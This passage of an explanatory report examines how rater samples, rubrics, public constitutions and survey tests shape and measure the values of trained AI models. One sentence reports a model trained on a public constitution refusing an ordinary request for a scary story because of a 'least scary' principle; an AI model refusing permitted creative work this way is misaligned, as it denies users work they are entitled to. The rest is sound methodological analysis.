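All three differences were statistically significant. The differences in emotional awareness amount to about five more responses in every hundred. Rater traits can therefore affect a model, but these effects were modest even though each model learned from only one of the groups being compared. Real samples are usually less extreme. If the effect grew linearly with the share of women, raising that share from half to three-quarters would reduce toxicity by only about 0.009. The effect may not be linear, though, because a small change in an almost even split can reverse a model's usual answer.

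Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change a model's emotional awareness (*p* = .86), and training on liberal or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change its toxicity (*p* = .50 and .88). This is some evidence against the idea that a model picks up a group's whole outlook from a narrow set of ratings. But the researchers checked only two qualities, so they could have missed changes in others, such as political opinions.

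It's less clear that the models trained on ratings from women, liberals and White participants were better, although the paper calls the differences improvements. GPT-4o-mini's judgements of emotional awareness may be closer to those of liberal participants, which would raise the scores of models trained on their ratings. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with about 85 per cent on average, but two people can't represent all the groups in the study. Members of the same group also often disagreed with each other. Agreement within groups on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

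How the researchers used the ratings often made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. The table below gives the differences in toxicity.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | −0.044 |
| Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote | −0.084 |
| Keeping every rating instead of only unanimous ones | −0.203 |

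The amount of data may explain some of this. Raters disagreed about most responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings left a much smaller dataset. A majority vote left one label per response, while keeping every rating left about three on average. But averaging the ratings also left one label per response, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all (0.229 against 0.242). A majority vote therefore seems to lose information as well as quantity, perhaps about whether raters were narrowly split or nearly agreed. The comparison of scales is weaker evidence, because the researchers converted the five-point ratings afterwards and dropped neutral answers from the two-point version.

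### An experiment with simulated raters

Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, tested whether a model trained on a whole population's choices serves some groups better than others. All their raters were simulated: 5,000 "villagers" with ages, incomes, education levels and personalities based largely on US data. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 50,000 of the villagers' preferences about responses to everyday problems.

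Age, income and occupation made no significant difference to how much better the trained model matched a villager's preferences. The improvement was larger for more educated villagers, but the coefficient was only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sample this large can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. The subject of the problem mattered far more. Improvement was 0.075 lower for social and relationship problems than for money and work problems.

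The same family of models generated the responses, was trained on the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment may show more about how Llama-3 portrays people than about how people differ. The researchers found the same pattern in education and subject when they removed or shuffled the villagers' profiles. This check makes the pattern less likely to depend on the information the judge had about each villager, but it can't replace a test with real people.

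### When developers' choices outweigh the raters'

The effect of a set of ratings depends on the training method and the other training goals. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243. Adding ratings of emotional awareness cut the reduction to 0.159, and using the combined ratings with a different training method, group relative policy optimisation, cut it to 0.020. A rater group's influence could shrink for the same reasons.

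Later training can override a skewed sample almost entirely. Suppose the medical chatbot has been trained to give the direct answer 73 per cent of the time, and its developer then adds another stage with comparisons written to company policy. If 60 per cent of these favour the cautious answer, and the new stage starts from the existing model with the same penalty strength, the rate of direct answers falls to about 5 per cent. For a model first trained on the true share, the rate would fall from 12 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Both models now follow the policy by giving the cautious answer almost every time, although the original sampling error still affects how often they give the direct one.

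Developers can also choose raters who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. They also wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and they acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences".

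Such a screen can skew a sample that began in the right proportions. Suppose that members of group A agree with the developers on 80 per cent of test items and members of group B on 70 per cent. A strict cut-off at 75 per cent would leave only group A, 60 per cent of whom prefer the direct medical answer. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and the penalty strength was 0.1, the trained model would give the direct answer 98 per cent of the time, although only 45 per cent of adults want it.

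Whether that counts as an error depends on the target population. Coyne argues that raters don't need to represent the public if their job is to apply the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers have time for. Complaints that the raters are unrepresentative are fair if the developers present the result as what the public wants.

For its 2022 preference data, Anthropic let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, though it discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. The 28 people who supplied most of those comparisons therefore had more room to express their own values than InstructGPT's raters did.

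## What happens when answers are condensed into written values, rules or rubrics?

A reward model turns raters' choices into scores that nobody can read as a statement of values. Other methods first turn people's answers into text, such as a description of one person, a list of criteria for a good response, or a constitution. The text rarely records who gave the answers or what they had read just before answering.

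### Writing a description of one person

Sorensen and colleagues used one model, the encoder, to write a profile of each rater and another, the decoder, to predict ratings from that profile. They randomly split each rater's past ratings, showed one part to the encoder and had the decoder predict the other. They told the encoder it could speculate about the person's values as long as its list was exhaustive. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

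To measure how much a profile helps, they compared this decoder with one that knew nothing about the rater. Each decoder gives a probability to every possible rating. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose, so better predictions mean a lower loss. The usable information in a profile is the fall in loss:

$$I = \text{loss without the profile} - \text{loss with the profile}$$

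Loss is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. On OpinionQA, a set of answers to US opinion surveys, the loss was 0.987 without a profile and 0.870 with one, a reduction of 0.117. Showing the decoder up to 32 of the person's own answers instead reduced the loss by 0.158. The profile therefore preserved 74 per cent of the information in those answers.

| Dataset | Person's own examples | Profile | All recorded demographics | Share preserved by the profile |
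|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 76% |
| DICES (toxic conversations) | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 0.305 | 0.286 | None recorded | 94% |

The highest figure comes from ValuePrism, where the researchers treated each value, right or duty, rather than each person, as a separate rater. A single value is easier to put into words than a person is. For human raters, the share ranges from 71 to 76 per cent, but the total is modest. On OpinionQA, the decoder typically gave the person's real answer a probability of 37 per cent with no information, 42 per cent with a profile and 44 per cent with the examples.

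Profiles predicted hate speech and toxicity ratings much better than demographics did. OpinionQA was the exception, because political affiliation strongly predicts answers to political questions. PRISM had only about 8,000 ratings, which made its figures too noisy to use. Its profiles appeared to preserve 220 per cent of the information in the examples they came from.

Sorensen and colleagues also looked for a few profiles that could replace everyone's individual ones. Their algorithm starts with 100 randomly chosen profiles and searches for the two, four or eight that together best fit the raters' known ratings. It then assigns each new rater to whichever of these best fits that person's known ratings. On OpinionQA, four such clusters provided 0.109 nats of information, compared with 0.091 for grouping people by political ideology, the most predictive single trait. For hate speech, four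 clusters provided 0.029 nats, compared with 0.010 for grouping people by how important religion is to them.

The comparison is biased towards the clusters, because the algorithm assigns people to clusters using their own ratings, while demographic groups are defined without them. In DICES, two clusters, roughly people with high and low tolerance for offensive language, gave 0.064 nats of information, while grouping by country gave 0.002. Four clusters cut across every demographic group in the data. The result still matters for sampling, because a developer could fill every quota for age, sex and country and still recruit too many tolerant people.

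### How order effects and missing people affect a profile

Two of the eight DICES cluster profiles include a line about concentrating on the last turn or statement in a conversation, which is a reading habit rather than a value. The encoder lists whatever might explain the ratings, so an order effect can end up in a profile too.

Suppose two groups of raters hold identical views on hate speech, but one group starts with a vicious post and the other with a mild one. The first group then flags 40 per cent of the remaining posts and the second flags 60 per cent. An encoder may describe the first group as tolerant and the second as sensitive, even though their values are the same. If the held-out ratings come from the same session, these descriptions will still improve predictions. A profile that perfectly separated the two groups would provide 0.020 nats of predictive information, a third of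 what the real hate speech profiles provided.

If all the raters had started with the vicious post, the profiles would gain nothing from its effect, because the decoder without profiles would learn the same lowered average. Every prediction would contain the error, but the measure of information would not show it. Researchers could detect order effects that differ between raters by writing profiles from one session and testing them on another with a different order.

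A kind of person missing from the dataset is harder to detect. The training and test raters come from the same dataset, so a kind of person absent from one group is usually absent from the other, and the absence doesn't lower the test score. A researcher could write a profile for such a person by hand, but the decoder would have seen no examples of how similar people rate things.

Small groups can also disappear during clustering. If 1 per cent of raters hold a distinctive view, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 starting profiles comes from them (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even if one does, the algorithm minimises the total loss over all raters, so it is unlikely to give one of its eight clusters to so few people. It then assigns them to the closest of the other clusters, even if none fits them well.

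The text also depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions, but profiles that two smaller models wrote from the same kind of examples made predictions worse than they were with no profile. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily.

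To check whether the decoder follows the text sensibly, the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions to match. It matched them correctly in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, but the researchers had chosen the pairs whose predictions differed most. The test also shows only that the predictions agree with the profile, not that the profile describes the rater accurately. The researchers leave it to future work to ask people whether they feel well represented.

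### From rankings to a rubric

CoVal condenses answers into a rubric of criteria for a good response to each prompt. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 consultation first ranked four responses. They then saw six supplied criteria and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Finally, they could write and rate their own criteria. Other participants didn't see these, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it.

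Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory, hard to apply or irrelevant. They published the remaining criteria, about 15,000 for 986 prompts, as CoVal-full, so even this version is edited. Each prompt had an average of 15.4 criteria from an average of 16.7 participants. To make CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers reworded every criterion as something to do, merged those with the same meaning and chose at most four highly rated ones that did not conflict.

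The shorter, core version of a rubric can hide a disagreement among participants. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full rubric includes one criterion for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone without scolding. The core rubric has neither. Under its criteria, the model should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage advertising for men only. Someone who read only the core rubric would not learn that participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should moralise.

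In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another is that it should keep a neutral tone and not give personal opinions. The core criteria are meant to be compatible, but it's hard to see how a response could fully satisfy both of these. Many people also reject the first. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in their participant pool, and a pool from other countries might have produced the opposite criterion.

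### How supplied criteria anchor the answers

Hitzig and colleagues say that the six supplied criteria made the task easier but may have shifted people's answers towards those criteria, an effect called anchoring, or left out concerns specific to a prompt.

The list of supplied criteria could affect the results in two ways. Participants who read a criterion about giving both sides of an argument may start to care about balance and rate it highly, so the ratings may overstate people's interest in it. Those who already cared about balance have no reason to add it to their own criteria when it is already on the list, so the criteria participants write will understate that interest.

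The scoring rule treats the two kinds of criteria differently as well. In CoVal-full, each criterion that a response meets adds

$$\text{average rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

to its score, where *n* is the number of people who rated the criterion. The researchers then divide the total by the highest score that any response could achieve. If 16 people give a supplied criterion an average of 6, it adds 12 points before this division. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 6 adds 6 points. Sixteen times as many raters therefore count for only twice as much.

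But the averages aren't comparable. The average for a supplied criterion includes ratings from people who barely care about it, while only the author rates a criterion she wrote, and few people write down something they don't care about. This is a small case of selection bias. If she gives her own criterion a 10, it adds almost as much as the supplied criterion that 16 people rated.

A split-ballot experiment could measure the list's effect by asking half of the participants for their own criteria before showing them the six on the list. A separate test could vary whether participants read the four responses first, because the responses may also suggest what to ask for.

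### Testing the rubrics on new rankings

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part before and 297, from 31 countries, were new. For each of 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three responses: the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet criteria from the rubric, and a version rewritten the same number of times to be clearer and more helpful in general.

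When a rubric gave two responses different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The rubrics predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching its order on 75 per cent of pairs for CoVal-full and 76 per cent for CoVal-core.

These figures are compatible because people disagree. If 70 per cent of people prefer the more popular response in a typical pair, even someone who always knew which response was more popular would correctly predict only 70 per cent of individual choices. A rubric that identified the more popular response in 75 per cent of pairs would correctly predict 60 per cent of individual choices (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). Much of the apparent inaccuracy may therefore come from disagreement between people that no single ranking could capture.

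On the original four responses, the match with the crowd's ranking was lower, at 61 per cent for CoVal-full and 58 per cent for CoVal-core, even though participants had written their criteria just after reading those responses. The researchers caution against comparing the two tests, because the responses differed in number and in how widely their scores varied. The newer test may also have been easier in one respect, because one of its three responses was written with access to the rubric.

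The rubrics predicted the choices of new participants about as well as those of returning ones, which is good evidence that the criteria apply beyond the people who wrote them. It is weaker evidence that they apply to people who would never join such a study, because the new participants also chose to take part.

### From public statements to a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* started from general statements instead of responses to particular prompts. Its appendix describes a stricter entry screen than the main text. The study invited only people who had read news about generative AI in the past four months and had also discussed it with friends or family in the past month. The screen therefore probably excluded a larger share of adults from voting than a poll about ChatGPT alone would suggest.

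Participants wrote 1,127 statements, which Huang and colleagues reduced to 275 by moderation and then, after the consensus cut-off and merging, to 75 principles.

Their published lists show what happened to the 21 seed statements. Nine of them reappear, alone or merged with others, in the 75 principles, most of which came from participants. For five of the nine, participants had written something similar, either because they would have thought of it anyway or because they were repeating what they had just read. The other four, such as the one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, appear with no participant's statement merged into them.

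The researchers had marked eight of the seeds as potentially controversial, including the one about prioritising marginalised communities. None of the eight became a principle, although another statement that partly overlaps with them, on conspiracy theories, did. Nine of the other 13 seeds became principles. This follows from the consensus rule, which requires high support in both opinion groups. The resulting constitution lists what the participants agreed on, which a reader could easily mistake for what mattered most to them.

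### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis shows one statement at a time and chooses it by a weighted lottery. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the weight as

$$\left[P_{\text{agree}} \times (1 - P_{\text{pass}}) \times (1 + E) \times \left(1 + 2^{\,3 - N/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here *N* is the number of votes so far, and the two *P* terms are the estimated chances that a participant agrees or passes. *E*, the statement's extremity, is larger for statements that help separate the opinion groups. The last term boosts new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes arrive. To estimate each chance, Polis adds one to the number of votes of that kind and two to the total, so each estimate is one half before anyone votes.

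The following weights assume that *E* is zero.

| Votes so far | Weight in the lottery |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 80 agree, 10 disagree, 10 pass | 0.50 |
| 40 agree, 50 disagree, 10 pass | 0.13 |
| 40 agree, 10 disagree, 50 pass | 0.04 |

A new statement is about ten times as likely to come up as an established popular one. An unpopular statement comes up less often, unless it is divisive. With an *E* of 1, the weight in the third row would quadruple to about 0.51.

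Passes lower a statement's weight in two ways, by reducing the estimated chance of agreement and by raising the estimated chance of a pass. The statement in the last row gets a twelfth of the weight of the popular one, even though four-fifths of the people who took a side agreed with it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert statements because of their technical language. Statements from a group that uses unfamiliar terms could get less attention for the same reason.

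Early votes affect a statement's weight the most. If the first five voters all agree with a statement, its weight is 36 times what it would be if all five disagreed. When opinion is evenly split, each of these runs happens by chance about once in 32 statements. A statement that starts with five disagreements can recover because any admitted statement may appear to anyone at any time, according to the project's *Semi Randomly*. But it will collect votes more slowly, so its estimated support will be less precise.

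An excellent statement might also have failed if it was submitted near the end of the consultation, because too few voters were left. The consensus score uses the same cautious estimates, so a statement with four votes in each group, all in favour, scores (5/6)², or 0.69, and misses the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with unanimous support needs five votes in each group to pass, which takes about 15 votes in total if the smaller group casts a third of them.

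Polis formed the groups from incomplete data, because most participants voted on only a small share of the statements. Before grouping people, it replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. This can make people look more alike than they are, especially if a minority's distinctive views concern statements that few of its members saw.

Huang and colleagues mention only one change to how Polis collects votes, which is that participants had to cast at least 30 votes before writing, so the standard lottery presumably applied. Other platforms also have to choose what to show first. In *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, Janssens (2026) argues that there are more appropriate ways to sort proposals based on the approvals they receive.

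### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained their two models in the same way except for the constitution. The models performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

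The clearest difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which only the public's constitution mentions.

Some of a model's answers can be matched to a single principle. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one and the model with the public's constitution refused. One of the public's principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". People who wanted a gentle chatbot may have voted for it without meaning to ban horror stories. The researchers acknowledge that participants would have needed examples of model behaviour to see how an abstract principle would affect a model's answers. OpenAI's later consultation did provide examples,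 which risked shaping the criteria.

The votes also influenced only part of the training. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human preference data, so the raters who produced those data influenced the public's model too. The constitution affected training on harmful prompts, where a principle about creativity or convenience had few chances to matter. The researchers used the same harmful prompts for both models.

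The experiment produced only one public constitution, so it can't show how much a different sample or list of seeds would have changed the model. Measuring that would require running the consultation at least twice, with new participants or seeds, and training a model on each result.

### What outsiders can check

The three methods leave different records.

| | Value profiles | CoVal | Collective Constitutional AI |
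|---|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders read? | The encoder's instructions, cluster descriptions and sample profiles | Criteria and their ratings, in full and condensed form | Anonymised input data, code, seeds, merged statements and both constitutions |
| How can they check a written value? | Compare it with the person's ratings | Look up its ratings in CoVal-full | Compare it with the statements and votes behind it |
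| Which step depends most on judgement? | A model's guess about why someone gave those ratings | Cleaning and merging, mainly by models | Moderation and merging by the researchers |

When readers can see which statements were merged, they can find mistakes and debatable choices. In the appendix to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the entry for a principle about accepting all kinds of people lists two statements about asking users for clarification, apparently because of a copying error. The researchers merged similar statements to avoid counting any idea several times, but at least five of the 75 principles are still about giving truthful or factual answers, in slightly different words. They also combined three statements about disability into a single principle.

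CoVal makes it easier to test how much such choices matter. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that a reader who objects to a criterion could remove it, recalculate the scores and see whether the ranking of models changes. This doesn't work for criteria that are absent because the people who would have written them didn't take part. A reader could make up such a criterion and add it, but would have to guess how many people support it.

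It is harder to check who is missing from the public's constitution, because Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group. They were concerned about privacy and about claiming to speak for particular groups. Those concerns are reasonable, but without a breakdown nobody can tell whether older or poorer participants voted differently.

To look for order effects, outsiders would need to know what each person saw and when. This means keeping the original sequence of ratings for value profiles and recording every statement shown to each participant, in order, for Polis. Such a record would not help with CoVal, because everyone did the tasks in the same order.

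## Can a model's survey answers show whose values it represents?

To find out whose values a trained model has, researchers can ask it questions that people have already answered. They compare its answers with those of several human groups and conclude that it represents the closest group. This is often unreliable, because even the closest group's answers can still differ greatly from the model's, and reordering the answer options can change which group is closest.

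### How the usual test works

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls. They gave a model each question and recorded how likely it was to continue with A, B, C or D. These probabilities, excluding refusals, form the model's answer distribution. They compared this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or widowed people.

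Their score reflects the fact that "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". It uses the Wasserstein distance *W*, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. With *N* options, the alignment on one question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Suppose that 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a group choose the four options on a scale, and the model gives them probabilities of 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent. The distance is 0.6 steps, so the alignment is 0.8. The alignment would be 0.63 for a group that splits evenly over the four options, so by this test the model represents the first group better.

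On most topics, the answers of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Training on human feedback shifted models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. All nine models poorly represented Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the test to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But the model gave only a 1.35 per cent probability to the answer that a strong economy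 matters more than a good democracy, which 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose. When the researchers asked the model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer.

Researchers still use OpinionQA, but there are now many alternatives. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) counts fourteen earlier instruments for measuring a model's values or cultural leanings, only three of which had any reported reliability statistics.

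### The human answers contain errors too

OpinionQA's human answers come from Pew's American Trends Panel, which had an average error of 7.8 percentage points in the 2016 test against known figures. On a yes-or-no question, an error of that size can change the alignment score by 0.078, which is more than the full range of scores for text-davinci-003, one of the OpenAI models in the study, from 0.66 for very conservative people to 0.72 for liberals. Averaging over 1,498 questions won't cancel an error that recurs across them, such as every group having too many people who follow politics.

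Question order can also change which group's answers are closest to a model's. Suppose a model gives a 78 per cent probability of "yes" when asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have an abortion. In the experiments by Stark and colleagues, that is closer to the German figure than the Dutch one if people heard this question first, but closer to the Dutch figure if they had just been asked about birth defects. Researchers usually ask a model each question on its own, whereas people answer it partway through a questionnaire.

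### When option order determines the model's answer

People also tend to favour early options when reading a list and late ones when hearing it. Models show different biases. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the label "A", and small ones often chose that option almost regardless of the question.

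The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many option orders. Models without instruction tuning gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

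A model that gives every answer equal probability, whatever the question, will seem to represent any group whose members are closely divided. Suppose 55 per cent of group X and 80 per cent of group Y say yes to a question, and the model gives yes and no a probability of 50 per cent each. Its alignment is 0.95 with X and 0.70 with Y, although it reflects the views of neither group.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA surveys. Among the age and marital-status groups in OpinionQA, people aged 65 or over and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers, which could explain why models seemed to represent them poorly. Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the answer options as a check and reported that their results held, but a score that stays low after shuffling can still reflect how evenly a group's answers are spread. The census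 questions are weak evidence about values, since a model has no sex or health insurance to report.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for five known human biases, including the preference for early options in written surveys. No model matched people on all five, and the models also changed their answers in response to typing errors that do not affect people's answers. Because these models did not react to survey design as people do, using the same design for both may not make a comparison fair. How well a model matched human opinions also did not indicate whether it shared human biases, so a good match under one survey design may not hold under another.

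These studies tested models that are now old, but large order effects also appeared in a January 2026 study of a small model, Phi-3-mini. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked the model 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They told it to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and reversed the answer scale half the time. After converting the reversed answers back, they found that the average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.47 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order.

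That shift of about 0.20 equals 0.6 of a step on a four-point scale. Changing the instruction from "conservative" to "liberal" moved the average by only 0.04 in the original order. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because some differences between groups will cancel when averaged over the questions. Williams and colleagues handled the order effect by combining the two orders, which gives an average of about 0.37, a figure neither order produced.

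### How newer models respond

Order effects in recent models are often small, but there are large exceptions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models favoured the first option by an average of 2.1 points, and 83 per cent of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 trials. But OpenAI's gpt-5-mini favoured the first option by 15.8 points when restating its view in open form and the last option by 23.3 points when answering yes or no, so a correction based on one format would have increased the bias in the other.

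*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) used policy scenarios rather than opinion surveys and put the options in random order. In arms control scenarios with two options, a GPT model chose the second 61.8 per cent of the time and a Claude model 54.7 per cent. Moving an option from first to second place therefore raised its share by about 24 percentage points for GPT and 9 for Claude. Neither model showed a detectable position effect on nuclear proliferation, so a test on one topic can't rule out an effect on another.

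*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the order of the answer options affected the responses of every model it tested on OpinionQA. The effect was modest for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose distance from human answers ranged from 0.267 to 0.285 across option orders.

Comparing models with each other seems safer than matching one to a country. Didenko and colleagues used scenarios in which either choice was legitimate to place 20 models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Changing the framing shifted scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models' rank order held across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings. These results support a claim that one model is more secular than another, but not a claim that either has the values of a particular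 country, such as Sweden.

The Western tilt that Durmus and colleagues found has persisted. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on World Values Survey questions in ten countries. When told to answer as a typical human or a typical person from a named country, the models predicted British answers relatively well but did significantly worse on under-represented countries such as Ghana. Describing individual respondents' values to the model reduced the error, especially for those countries.

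Even then, the models' answers varied much less than people's. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers kept only about 24 per cent of the variance in the World Values Survey. Such uniform answers distort the test in the opposite direction from the even split that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. A model that always answers yes has an alignment of 0.55 with group X and 0.80 with group Y, so it now seems to represent Y.

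### Simulated respondents and the relations between answers

In silicon sampling, researchers give a model the age, sex, politics and other traits of an invented person and have it answer a survey as that person. They repeat this for many invented people and use the results in place of a human sample. This tests how well a model can imitate a group, not whose values it expresses by default. A model might imitate conservatives accurately and still give liberal answers when nobody assigns it a role.

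Models often imitate human survey respondents crudely. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 simulated Americans. On racial diversity and drug addiction, GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly identical answers for all of them, while real respondents disagreed with one another. Rewording the questions in neutral, third-person language generally brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared two models with the European Social Survey in 30 countries and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

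A model can match a population's percentages on every survey question and still produce the wrong combinations of answers. Suppose half of a population thinks that children should above all be obedient, and the same half thinks that religion should guide the law. If a model draws each simulated person's two answers independently, 50 per cent still agree with each statement, but half of the simulated people agree with only one of them, which no real person does. A developer who used these answers to learn which values go together would conclude that the two views are unrelated.

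The way researchers create simulated people can cause the same problem. Chapala and colleagues drew each trait separately according to its share in the population, so a simulated person's party was unrelated to her ideology. Among real people, the two are closely linked, and no model could restore that link by answering well for each simulated person.

Williams and colleagues measured how answers vary together across their ten groups, for example whether groups that value family more also respect authority more. They compared the model that had received instructions with a version fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. The fine-tuned version's answers to individual questions were closer to people's, but its pattern of relations between answers correlated less with the human pattern (0.09, against 0.16 for the instructed model). The patterns from two random halves of the human data correlated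 at 0.999. Because these figures use group averages, they don't show how answers combine within one person.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole respondents, each represented by up to 100 answers. For every human respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one and to the most similar other human. They then took the 95th percentile of each set of distances, which shows how well the simulation covers people with less typical views:

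$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d_{95}(\text{human to nearest simulated respondent})}{d_{95}(\text{human to nearest other human})}$$

A value near 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the population about as well as another human sample would.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
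| Each answer drawn separately from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn to match human percentages and the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, which ignores any connection between a person's views. The two statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to reproduce. Most of the models were also small or cheap. Larger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and settings with more reasoning sometimes matched or beat the separate draws. None beat the method that linked pairs of questions, though later models may do better.

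### What a sound comparison needs

Researchers should ask each question in several option orders and publish the spread of answers as well as the average. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations of the list are enough to put every option in every position. Scales such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" need only the original and reversed orders, since shuffling them would confuse the reader.

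The test should also include answers in the model's own words. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the answer letter a model is most likely to produce first often differs from the answer it gives in free text. Didenko and colleagues describe another benchmark, STONIC, in which the median correlation between a model's values on a questionnaire and in free text was 0.04. They also mention a spot check in which GPT-4 favoured neither side in five of six free-text answers. A forced-choice question would have recorded a preference each time, much as a survey can record an opinion from someone who has none.

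To check how answers combine, researchers need each person's full set of responses, not just the published percentages for each question. They also have to let a simulated person's later answers depend on earlier ones.

Any estimate of uncertainty has to include the sampling error in the human answers. As *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) points out, a human study estimates its distribution by sampling many people, while a study of a model typically reads the distribution from the model's probabilities for the next word. Running the model thousands of times makes the model's figure more precise without reducing the uncertainty about the people. Chapala and colleagues, for instance, computed their confidence intervals by resampling only the simulated answers.

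Suppose a model gives a 52 per cent probability of answering yes to a question, and the true shares of people who would answer yes are 50 per cent in one group and 56 per cent in another. If each survey has 400 randomly chosen respondents, the second group will look closer to the model about three times in ten. Asking more questions would reduce that chance, but selection bias in either survey could still reverse the result. Before naming a closest group, researchers should check that it stays closest when they vary the human figures within the plausible survey error.

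## Which corrections work, and what can they not repair?

Developers can reduce these biases while collecting answers or adjust the data afterwards. Collection takes priority because random sampling and random ordering protect against differences that nobody thought to measure, while a statistical adjustment can correct only for the traits it includes.

### Remedies during collection

| Remedy | What does it address? | What does it cost? |
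|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | Selection bias, even on unmeasured traits | Money and time, especially for small groups |
| Quotas | Wrong proportions of known groups | Slow recruitment of rare groups |
| Staggered release | Differences in who is free at each hour | Days or weeks instead of hours |
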